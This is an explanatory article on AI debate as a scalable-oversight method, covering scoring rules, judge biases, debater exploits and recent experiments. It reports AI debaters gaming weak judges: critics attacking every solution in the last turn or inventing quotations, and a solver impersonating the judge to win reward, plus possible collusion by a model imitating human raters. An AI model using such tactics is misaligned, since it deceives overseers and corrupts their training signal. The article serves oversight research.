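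Asking for the judge's best guess always produces a winner, but it rewards debaters for appealing to the judge's biases. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a training run in which one model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often said at first that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposed solutions still became more accurate during training, so a judge's rulings can get worse without ruining the answers. Possible remedies include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, and having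 both sides make their final statements at the same time.

The judge could also give a graded score, such as the probability that each side is right. A judge who could not tell would give each side 50%, so a liar who expected to lose would still gain from reaching a leaf the judge cannot check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists as an open question whether training should give more weight to verdicts in which the human raters are confident. Hesitant verdicts would then count for little, which would also help a debater who would otherwise lose. Confident verdicts would count the most, including wrong ones, so a dishonest debater would look for leaves where the judge is confident but mistaken.

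### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. This lets judges decide more of the final claims, because a judge who catches a debater in a lie can rule without weighing two technical cases. Without that assumption, catching a debater in a lie about a side issue might show very little about the main question, since the other debater could be lying too.

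The assumption will often be false, particularly early in training. Barnes and colleagues justify it with an argument about optimal play. Suppose judges who follow the instruction prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. When two liars debate, at least one of them wins no more than half the time and would do better by becoming honest. A liar facing an honest debater wins less than half the time, and could get even odds by becoming honest too. The only stable outcome is therefore for both to be honest, regardless of how the judge treats two liars.

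Barnes and colleagues worried that judges might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. This could greatly affect whether training ever produces a completely honest debater. Suppose a model has ten dishonest habits, and its chance of winning improves only once it drops all ten. Training then wouldn't reinforce dropping one or two. If the model avoided each habit independently in 10% of debates, it would avoid all ten in one debate in ten billion.

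A reader of the 2020 write-up thought the problem might be less severe. If many debates between liars end when one catches the other, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, if one debater lies in 20% of statements and the other in 10%, and both make statements at the same time, the more frequent liar will be the first to be caught alone about 69% of the time. That would reward debaters for lying less. But the reader added that this depends on how strict judges are about irrelevant points, because a debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

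### When both answers are nearly certain

A judge who picks the better-looking probability rewards exaggeration, as in the earlier example of an honest 98% against a dishonest 99.99%. The logarithmic scoring rule corrects this, but only if someone eventually learns the truth.

If nobody can check the leaf, the score has to use the judge's own probability, *p*, that the claim is true. When one debater says *a* and the other says *b*, the first debater's expected score relative to the second is:

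*p* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

If *a* is 98% and *b* is 99.99%, this is positive whenever *p* is below about 99.6%, so the honest debater wins unless the judge is extremely confident.

The rule works against an honest debater who is right to be almost certain. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest debater wins only if *p* is above about 98.9%. A judge who is 95% sure of the claim thinks it is very probably true but still gives the dishonest debater the better score, because 95% is closer to 96%. If the honest debater says 99.99%, the judge has to be about 99.3% sure for the honest debater to win.

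Barnes and Christiano's sample honest arguments had the same difficulty, since they often needed a judge who was at least 99% confident. Yet small differences in confidence can decide the main question. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true, the chance that they all are is only 29% if each has a 96% probability, but 97% if each has a 99.9% probability.

Using the judge's probability also means that the scoring rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge's opinion. A debater who expects the judge to be 95% sure of a claim should say 95%, even if the debater knows the claim is true.

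Conditioning each answer on the earlier ones solves a different problem, in which the honest debater knows that A and B cannot both be true but does not know which is false. It works well with logarithmic scores because a debater's score for A plus their score for "B, if A is true" equals their score for "A and B".

But conditioning doesn't always make the leaf easier to judge. Suppose the dishonest debater gives claims A and B 99% each, while the honest one gives A 50%, and B 1% if A is true. If the debate opens A and the judge has no idea whether it is true, the honest debater gains about 1.6 points. If it opens B and the judge has no idea whether B is true, the debaters score equally, since 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%. To win on B, the honest debater has to convince the judge that A rules out B.

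### Judges who make the same mistake every time

All these rules work badly if the judge is confident and wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch therefore depends on "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's imitations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the judge will face.

The sketch compares debate with a procedure far too long to run, which would write out the whole argument tree and have a judge assess every path through it. A successful debate protocol gives nearly the same answers with much less work. But if judges are consistently wrong about some kind of leaf, the full procedure may be wrong, and even a perfect debate would reproduce its mistakes. Irving, one of the sketch's authors, has written that systematic bias can break the safety argument at this first stage, before the debate protocol matters.

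The sketch treats random mistakes as less serious because they should average out over training. How quickly they do depends on the protocol. In the earlier example, where the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol is wrong on 1% of leaves, a liar's extra losses would stand out clearly only after roughly 700,000 debates on the same question. Systematic mistakes don't average out over any number of debates, and training would teach debaters to find them.

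A developer would need evidence that people's judgements are good enough and that the model imitating them is accurate. To test people's judgements, the sketch suggests trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare judgements with known answers. But judges who do well in mathematics may do worse elsewhere. Where there are no known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases, but they may miss unfamiliar ones, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The imitating model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. The sketch covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because it predicts less systematic bias there. It still describes good human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

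Experiments give some reason for concern that debate helps judges least when their prior beliefs are wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims. These judges were assessing whole debates, so the result doesn't show how they would do on the last claim alone.

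In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had appeared to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve, so success today may overstate how well the same people would supervise a stronger model.

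Better mathematics cannot simply replace the judge's answers. Some proof systems need no opponent because they turn logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The checker can then test a claim by setting *x* to a random number such as 7, and a false claim will usually give the wrong result. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but not what follows if "the study is flawed" equals 7. Debate avoids this problem by asking people only ordinary questions, so its theorems are compatible with human judgement, though they don't guarantee that the judgement is correct.

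### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving and Hilton, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The opponent, Bob, chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions as unreliable. If a marked question reaches the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

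With unlimited computing power, Alice, the proponent, can win only if she has an argument that holds no matter which answers Bob replaces. The judge's actual mistakes are one of the sets of answers Bob could have marked, so the argument holds despite them too. In effect, the protocol puts the burden of proof on Alice but limits how often Bob can invoke it.

The outcome then depends on which collection of questions the limit applies to. If people normally face a million questions, all equally often, and ε is 1%, Bob can mark 10,000 of them. If Alice's argument has only 1,000 leaves, he can mark every one and defeat her even if she is right. A reader raised a version of this objection, pointing out that the answers relevant to any one question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers.

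The limit could instead apply to the leaves that trained debaters reach. Bob could then mark only about ten of 1,000 equally common leaves. But it is much harder to believe that people are right about 99% of the leaves these debaters reach, because the debaters have learned to steer towards questions that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

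Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down. Irving and Hilton suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every answer stops him from adapting to the debate, and asking him about a random sample of questions shows whether he marks too many. But he would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving and Hilton would rather build up his choices as the debate proceeds, but they don't know how, because different branches can lead to the same questions.

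Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when the questions have no known answers. One reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. The other option was to raise ε until the system could no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This finds the most protection that still lets the system make progress, which may be less than developers need.

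## How can a debater exploit the rules?

A debater with a false answer loses once the debate narrows to the false part of its argument. It can avoid this by keeping the debate away from that part, which doesn't require inventing a better lie.

### Refusing to commit

In the free-text debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking whether "varying" meant that the overall density stayed constant, and then why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

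The answer to the first question makes no difference, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water whatever its density. But the question sounds reasonable, and a judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell whether it is a request for clarification or a delay. The honest debater now had two questions to answer and still hadn't received an answer to its own.

Barnes and colleagues considered making debaters commit to claims in advance and limiting each round to one disputed claim. If the last round decides the debate, a debater gains nothing by raising a new subject. But dishonest debaters could still reinterpret the claims they had committed to, so the team turned to cross-examination. Cross-examination also discourages vague answers, because a debater who declines to endorse a claim can't safely rely on it later.

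In the 2018 image game, the debaters choose which pixels of a handwritten digit the judge sees. The game was used to measure how much commitment can help. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong, so the liar could change which false digit it suggested during the game. With commitment, the liar had to stick to one digit, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one.

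| Pixels shown | Who moved first | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The liar's commitment helped the honest debater even more with four pixels than with six. With four, it raised the honest debater's average win rate from 59.7% to 85.2% and cut the advantage of moving second instead of first from 17 percentage points to 3.

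Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked, so the liar's losses weren't due to a poor choice of lie. Making the liar commit to one digit helped because the honest debater could choose pixels to refute that digit instead of guarding against all nine.

Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

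Pinning down a position in ordinary language is harder than naming a digit. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tied each debater's specific claim to a broader position. One false claim was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research. Its defender had to argue throughout consistently with the broader falsehood that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This requirement makes a lie easier to attack, but the experimenters could impose it only because they knew which broader position went with each false claim.

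Commitment also disadvantages honest debaters, who can't correct an answer they realise is wrong. Irving and colleagues accept that making debaters lose for switching arguments would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They justify the rule by assuming that fully trained debaters already use their best arguments, but debaters won't do so early in training.

A debater can also take a position too late for anyone to reply, as the critic in the mathematics debates did when it approved a solution and then attacked it in the final turn. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, recommends borrowing a rule from American policy debate, where speakers can't introduce new arguments in the last four speeches and the side with the burden of proof speaks last.

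Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggested in a reply that every argument should either appear in a debater's first speech or respond to something new. The judge would have to enforce this, and both sides would have to set out their whole case at the start, which rules out arguments too long to write down. Another commenter, David Africa, warned that extra roles and rules could make a protocol harder to analyse and weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

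### Making too many points

A debater can also make more claims than anyone has room to answer, which works best when unanswered claims count in its favour. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used such a rule for debates between language models, treating any unanswered argument as conceded. In policy debate, speakers fit in more arguments by reading at about 300 words per minute. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* asks whether models with a text limit would similarly debate in a compressed language that people don't use.

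Under the 2018 rule, refuting one point is enough to win, so debaters have a reason to make fewer claims. But the rule protects only an opponent who can find the false claim. If the subclaim to examine is chosen uniformly at random, a debater can still add true claims to make the false one less likely to be chosen.

Extra claims also use up the opponent's space. If each objection takes about 60 characters, the 250-character limit in the 2020 rules leaves room for four. If a debater made twelve subclaims, at least eight would go unanswered. If the debate then ended before its depth limit, the judge would assume there were no obvious objections to them. Barnes and colleagues' limit of four subclaims per argument prevents this.

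An extra point may also sway the judge directly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Giving one side an extra supporting reason shifted verdicts towards it by an estimated 11.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so this result alone doesn't establish an effect. Pooling it with three other manipulations gave a clearer shift of 8.6 points.

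The result may overstate the effect of ordinary padding, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Some of the shift could also be reasonable, since an extra reason may be extra evidence.

AI judges can be much more vulnerable to length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced by deducting points for going over, stopped the critic from dominating, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and still occasionally did so.

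The limit applied only to what the judge and the other debater could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the limit might prevent the critic from making some substantive criticisms, so the judge might miss subtle mistakes.

Limits can also hurt the side presenting the solution. In a separate test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the model to write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than in ordinary training without a critic, then fell rapidly. They suspect that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

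In the physics debates, an honest debater could use up nearly all the available space explaining one trick. Barnes and colleagues give a sample explanation of how the dishonest debater changed the meaning of "displacement" between rounds. The explanation takes 222 characters, which leaves 28 for every other objection.

Limiting the number of subclaims also makes some arguments deeper. Without a limit, an honest debater could present 64 pieces of evidence in one round, but would need three levels if each argument could contain only four subclaims. The formal protocol of Li and colleagues fixes the number of subclaims per argument before the debate starts, so a proponent with more than that must also add levels. At each added level, the opponent might choose the wrong subclaim to dispute.

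### Stalling

A debater who expects to lose can try to stop the debate from reaching anything the judge can check. When a coin toss decides who chooses the branch, one way to do this is to keep reopening the same question.

If the repeated question is the one the debate began with, reopening it sends the debate back to the start. The honest debater then has to win six tosses in a row to get six levels down, which takes 126 tosses on average.

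Barnes and Christiano introduced a **recursion payment**, a small deduction for choosing a branch. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept it.

| Who is willing to pay | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | The debate ends and the judge rules |
| One debater | That debater pays and chooses the branch |
| Both debaters | Chance decides which one pays and chooses |

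If both debaters expect another round to leave the judge's ruling unchanged, neither has a reason to pay for it. By the last round of the debate about primes, for example, the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, so narrowing the range further would achieve little.

Suppose a debater earns 1 point for winning and loses 0.02 points for choosing a branch. The honest debater has a 60% chance of winning if the judge rules now, and a 95% chance after opening the branch that contains the flaw. Giving up 0.02 points for an expected gain of 0.35 is clearly worthwhile. If the dishonest debater isn't willing to give up the points, the honest one chooses the branch without a coin toss.

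But the dishonest debater may also have a good reason to pay. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning if it can choose a safe branch, but only a 5% chance if the honest debater chooses. It will then offer to pay too, and the debater who chooses will be picked at random, as before payments were introduced.

Requiring debaters to give up more points to choose the branch doesn't solve this. The choice is worth 0.65 points to the dishonest debater, whose chance of winning is 70% in one branch and 5% in the other. It is worth the same to the honest debater, whose chances in those branches are 30% and 95%. Any requirement high enough to deter the dishonest debater would therefore deter the honest one too.

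Point deductions are more useful against moves that only cause delay. Each time the dishonest debater reopens an old question, it loses 0.02 points and only postpones its defeat, provided the honest debater keeps going. But the honest debater also loses 0.02 points whenever it wins a toss. In the example with 126 tosses, each side would win about 63 tosses and lose about 1.26 points in total, which is more than a win is worth. A persistent dishonest debater might therefore make the honest one give up.

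Payments can also deter an honest debater when nobody is stalling. If the flaw is 20 levels down, the honest debater must give up 0.40 points to reach it, even if the dishonest debater never competes for the choice. If reaching the flaw would raise the honest debater's chance of winning from 60% to 95%, it would gain only 0.35 points, so it should let the debate end. If the flaw were six levels down, the debater would give up only 0.12 points, and continuing would be worthwhile. Smaller payments per level would make deeper flaws worth pursuing, but they would also reduce what a debater loses by stalling.

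Elasky suggested using recursion payments against debaters who save an attack for the last turn. If the critic ended with a plainly wrong objection, the solver could pay for another round and explain the mistake. The critic would then gain less by waiting.

Some debaters may stall in the hope of a draw. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. This gives developers some reason to require a winner, although it doesn't show that the debaters were stalling. Requiring a winner also has a drawback when the judge has to guess.

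In the human debates, a losing debater could also keep restarting the debate after cross-examination. To reduce restarts, Barnes and Christiano asked debaters to tell each other beforehand how they planned to answer cross-examination questions.

A strict limit on returning to earlier points would prevent endless restarts, but honest debaters sometimes need to go back. In one of Barnes and Christiano's partial arguments about icebergs, the honest side would have had to go back and rebuild part of its case around gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air. AI debaters need fewer restarts because a saved copy of the debater can explain what an earlier statement meant, but a copy can't repair an honest argument that was badly organised from the start.

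## What have experiments shown?

Few experiments have let a ruling on one subclaim decide a debate. OpenAI's team tried this with people in 2019 and 2020, and Guan and Hou tried it with language models in 2026. In most other recent experiments, the debaters get more turns but the judge still rules on the whole answer, so these experiments test the value of criticism and rebuttal but not of narrowing.

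### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues originally planned a statistical study. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare these judges with people who had seen only the question, and with people who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They abandoned the plan because the workers rushed, and because the debates still failed with better judges who could talk to the debaters.

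The team replaced these comparisons with the target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. This was quicker to measure, and they wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage rather than a small statistical edge. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. The debaters also had to know the answer from understanding the problem, not just from having seen what happens. A question about slinkies did not meet this last requirement, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

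By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano were screening judges, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might solve the puzzle without the debate. Another person, who never saw the debate, answered the debaters' questions about what the puzzle meant.

The team's two public write-ups describe problems and fixes. They give no overall rate of correct verdicts to measure against the 90% target, and no controlled comparison between narrowed debates and free-text ones. This makes them better evidence of failure than of success. If a dishonest strategy keeps winning, the rules are flawed, even if the players wrote them. The remark that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" is much weaker evidence, because the same small group designed, tried and assessed the method.

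The main conclusion, that a debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can find, also rests on the team's own inspection. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the sample arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that such a test would be hard to interpret because models might be good at building these arguments even if people are not.

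### Judging every step separately

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a related experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and had not read the review.

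Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. It analysed 2,722 judgements and compared three versions of each argument: the bare claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims and quotations (depth 2).

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
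| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-off for a valid step after seeing the data, and did so separately for each depth. With another reasonable setting, accuracy at depth 2 is 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought could not say whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

Nobody selected a branch in this experiment, but the results are still relevant to narrowing. Rejecting an argument because of its least convincing step gives the same verdict as a debate in which the opponent always picks the step the judges find least convincing. The bottom row therefore suggests that such an opponent would have exposed 24 of the 25 false claims but also defeated 14 of the 24 true ones.

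Many of the mistakes were about inference steps. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges did not notice that the subclaims did not support the claim. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation could show that something was missing. A looser cut-off let through nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

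Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote the claims and arguments, and they chose claims that suited a depth of 2. Some judges at depth 2 saw more text than judges at depth 1, and some saw several steps of the same argument. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which suggests that any protocol that depends on one person's ruling on one leaf may be unreliable.

### Training models to narrow

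Guan and Hou ran what may be the only published experiment that trains language models in recursive debate. They used prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives each subclaim a probability and the proponent picks the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong for further debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

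Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and then trained separately. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Each leaf was checked several times and decided by majority vote. After every batch of debates, the opponent trained to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so assigning 0.7 to a true subclaim gave a penalty of 0.09. The proponent trained on every fifth batch and was rewarded for finding subclaims the opponent had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. Training lasted up to 100 batches.

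Neither debater learned much. The opponent's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The proponent's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain why. The first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to the first subclaim. The opponent gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. When a leaf is unrelated to the claim above it, a correct ruling on the leaf gives no evidence about the answer, so rewards based on that ruling are mostly noise.

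This was a failure of training, and it occurred before the protocol's own logic could take effect. The theory's guarantees hold only if the decompositions are valid and stable and the opponent's probabilities are good. Guan and Hou did not train the proponent to keep its subclaims relevant, and the opponent never became well calibrated, even though it learned from verdicts on individual subclaims. That is more feedback than the protocol provides, because the judge in a real debate rules only on the leaf.

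The abstract goes further than these results, reporting that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the opponent's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The evidence fits the claim that they conveyed no information. Exploitation is harder to support, because a proponent that had barely changed cannot have learned much about exploiting its opponent. Guan and Hou also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they have no larger run that could separate the two explanations. They do say that the results should not be taken to refute the protocol.

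The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments either. The trees were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws in them. Guan and Hou describe a comparison in which the opponent chooses the subclaim, but they report no results for it. Those results would have helped show whether the newer selection rule is better. They recommend first getting reliable leaf verdicts, then training the opponent on a fixed set of sensible subclaims, and testing obfuscation only once both debaters can learn.

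### Training against a critic

Training works better when the debaters do not have to build a tree. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both the solver and the critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It read the solution and one critique, then decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

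They compared this with training a solver alone against the same judge, and with training on the right answers themselves.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the recovered accuracy because developers could not tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

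In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested extra rounds. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. One critique then helped, and adding the solver's rebuttal helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal.

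In debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered in capital letters. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this "does not necessarily inspire confidence", but they argue that it is mostly acceptable because developers would keep only the solver's first answer.

This experiment was far from recursive debate. The judge had to rule on the final answer, so a critic who exposed a false step had not yet won. The answer could still be right, and the judge had to work out whether it was. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of the advantage of finding one local error. They also trained a critic using the right answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Narrowing is supposed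 to close this gap between recognising a wrong solution and convincing the judge, but the experiment did not test it.

The judge did worse in the other 2026 training run on mathematics, in which the critic learned to call every solution wrong. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model in that run could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier collection, and suggest that this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. It is hard to say why one judge did better than the other, because the models, problems and length limits all differed. Neither judge was asked to rule on just one step.

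### Why rebuttals helped in one experiment and not in another

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, published by the research group Arcadia Alignment in July 2026, imitates training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. Choosing the best-scoring solution from larger and larger samples shows what training would tend to reward. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

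On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual logic puzzles, but on formal proofs in the language Lean they lowered accuracy and made the solver win more often. Giving the solver extra thinking time instead of a debate worked less well on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

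Using the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis posted under the article found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over them gave a steadier score. If this holds in real training, much of the benefit may come from having a critic at all, and making it a stronger adversary may add little. But the experiment used so few questions that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

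Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in tests on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles. They compared debate with a consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it handles right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in the three pairings of models where it helped. Removing every rebuttal left 94% to 99% of the verdicts in those pairings unchanged.

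Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems, for a total of eight pairings. Rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven of them and lowered it from 0.625 to 0.575 in the eighth, which used the weakest models.

Arcadia Alignment selected solutions that had impressed the judge, which favours solutions with hidden mistakes, whereas Elasky and colleagues tested ordinary solutions that nobody had selected for persuasiveness. An extra round therefore has more mistakes to correct in Arcadia's experiment. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about training, where they think rebuttals might still be useful.

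The critics also had different instructions. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so the critic had to attack even correct solutions, and the solver could use a rebuttal to expose a false attack. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the solver. If it had already endorsed a correct solution, a rebuttal had little to correct. Julian Michael, who led the earlier debates about science fiction stories, commented that this sounded less like adversarial debate than a grader with some extra structure. Elasky accepted that the format was not adversarial.

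The selection of persuasive solutions and the rule against conceding look like better explanations than a weak judge for why rebuttals helped in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, although nobody has varied them one at a time. The judge answered with a single word, and Kenton and colleagues found that the rebuttal helped only a judge that could barely reason. But the pattern hardly changed when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason at length about the programming problems.

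Neither result shows whether narrowing works. A rebuttal gives the judge more to read about the same question, while narrowing replaces the question with a smaller one. Narrowing could help even where rebuttals don't, because it gives the judge a smaller claim to check. Rebuttals could also be useful where narrowing would fail, for example if the solver can show that a criticism is false but nobody can find the real flaw.

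In one of Arcadia Alignment's published examples, the judge correctly rejected a program after reading a critique that contained an arithmetic error. The program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a network with a centre and two ends, the program's formula gives 6. In the winning critique, the critic claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. The right number is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. If a debate had narrowed to this calculation, the judge would have had to choose between two wrong answers, 4 and 6.

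Judges may follow a critic without checking. For the larger Qwen models, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They warn that the critic probably makes its mistakes on harder questions, so some of that drop would have happened anyway. They still conclude that the judge was probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, even though its instructions told it to check. Having to rule on one small claim might force a judge to check, but their experiments did not include such a ruling.

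### Has anyone measured the time saved?

None of these experiments compared how long a judge needs for a narrowed debate with how long it takes to check the whole argument. The ten-minute limit in the physics debates was a target, and nobody measured how long the judges would have taken without narrowing. Ought's method needed more human work as the arguments got deeper, because people judged every step. Each argument took seven judgements at depth 1 and about 32 at depth 2.

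Researchers can measure an AI judge's work by counting words or computation, but a judge that does less work is not always more efficient. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to fool it. A fair test would give some judges the full argument and others only the disputed subclaim, then compare their accuracy and time. The test would need arguments short enough for people to check in full, whereas recursive debate is meant for longer ones.

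## Do courts, arbitrators and computer networks narrow disputes the same way?

Lawyers followed rules for narrowing disputes centuries before AI debate existed. English common-law courts once made the parties reply to each other until a single question remained, and the answer to that question normally decided the case. Modern courts and arbitrators are less strict, but some computer networks are stricter than any court and narrow a dispute to one instruction in a long computation.

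### Pleading to a single issue

Stephen's *Principles of Pleading in Civil Actions* (1901), an American edition of an 1824 English treatise, describes common-law pleading. The plaintiff began with a declaration stating the claim. Each side then had three ways to answer the other's last statement.

| Reply | What it admitted | What it disputed | Nearest move in recursive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
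| Traverse | Everything except one point of fact | That point | Disputing a subclaim |
| Demurrer | All the facts properly stated | Whether they justified the legal result | Disputing the inference step |
| Confession and avoidance | The facts stated so far | Their effect, because of some new fact | Objecting that the argument leaves something out |

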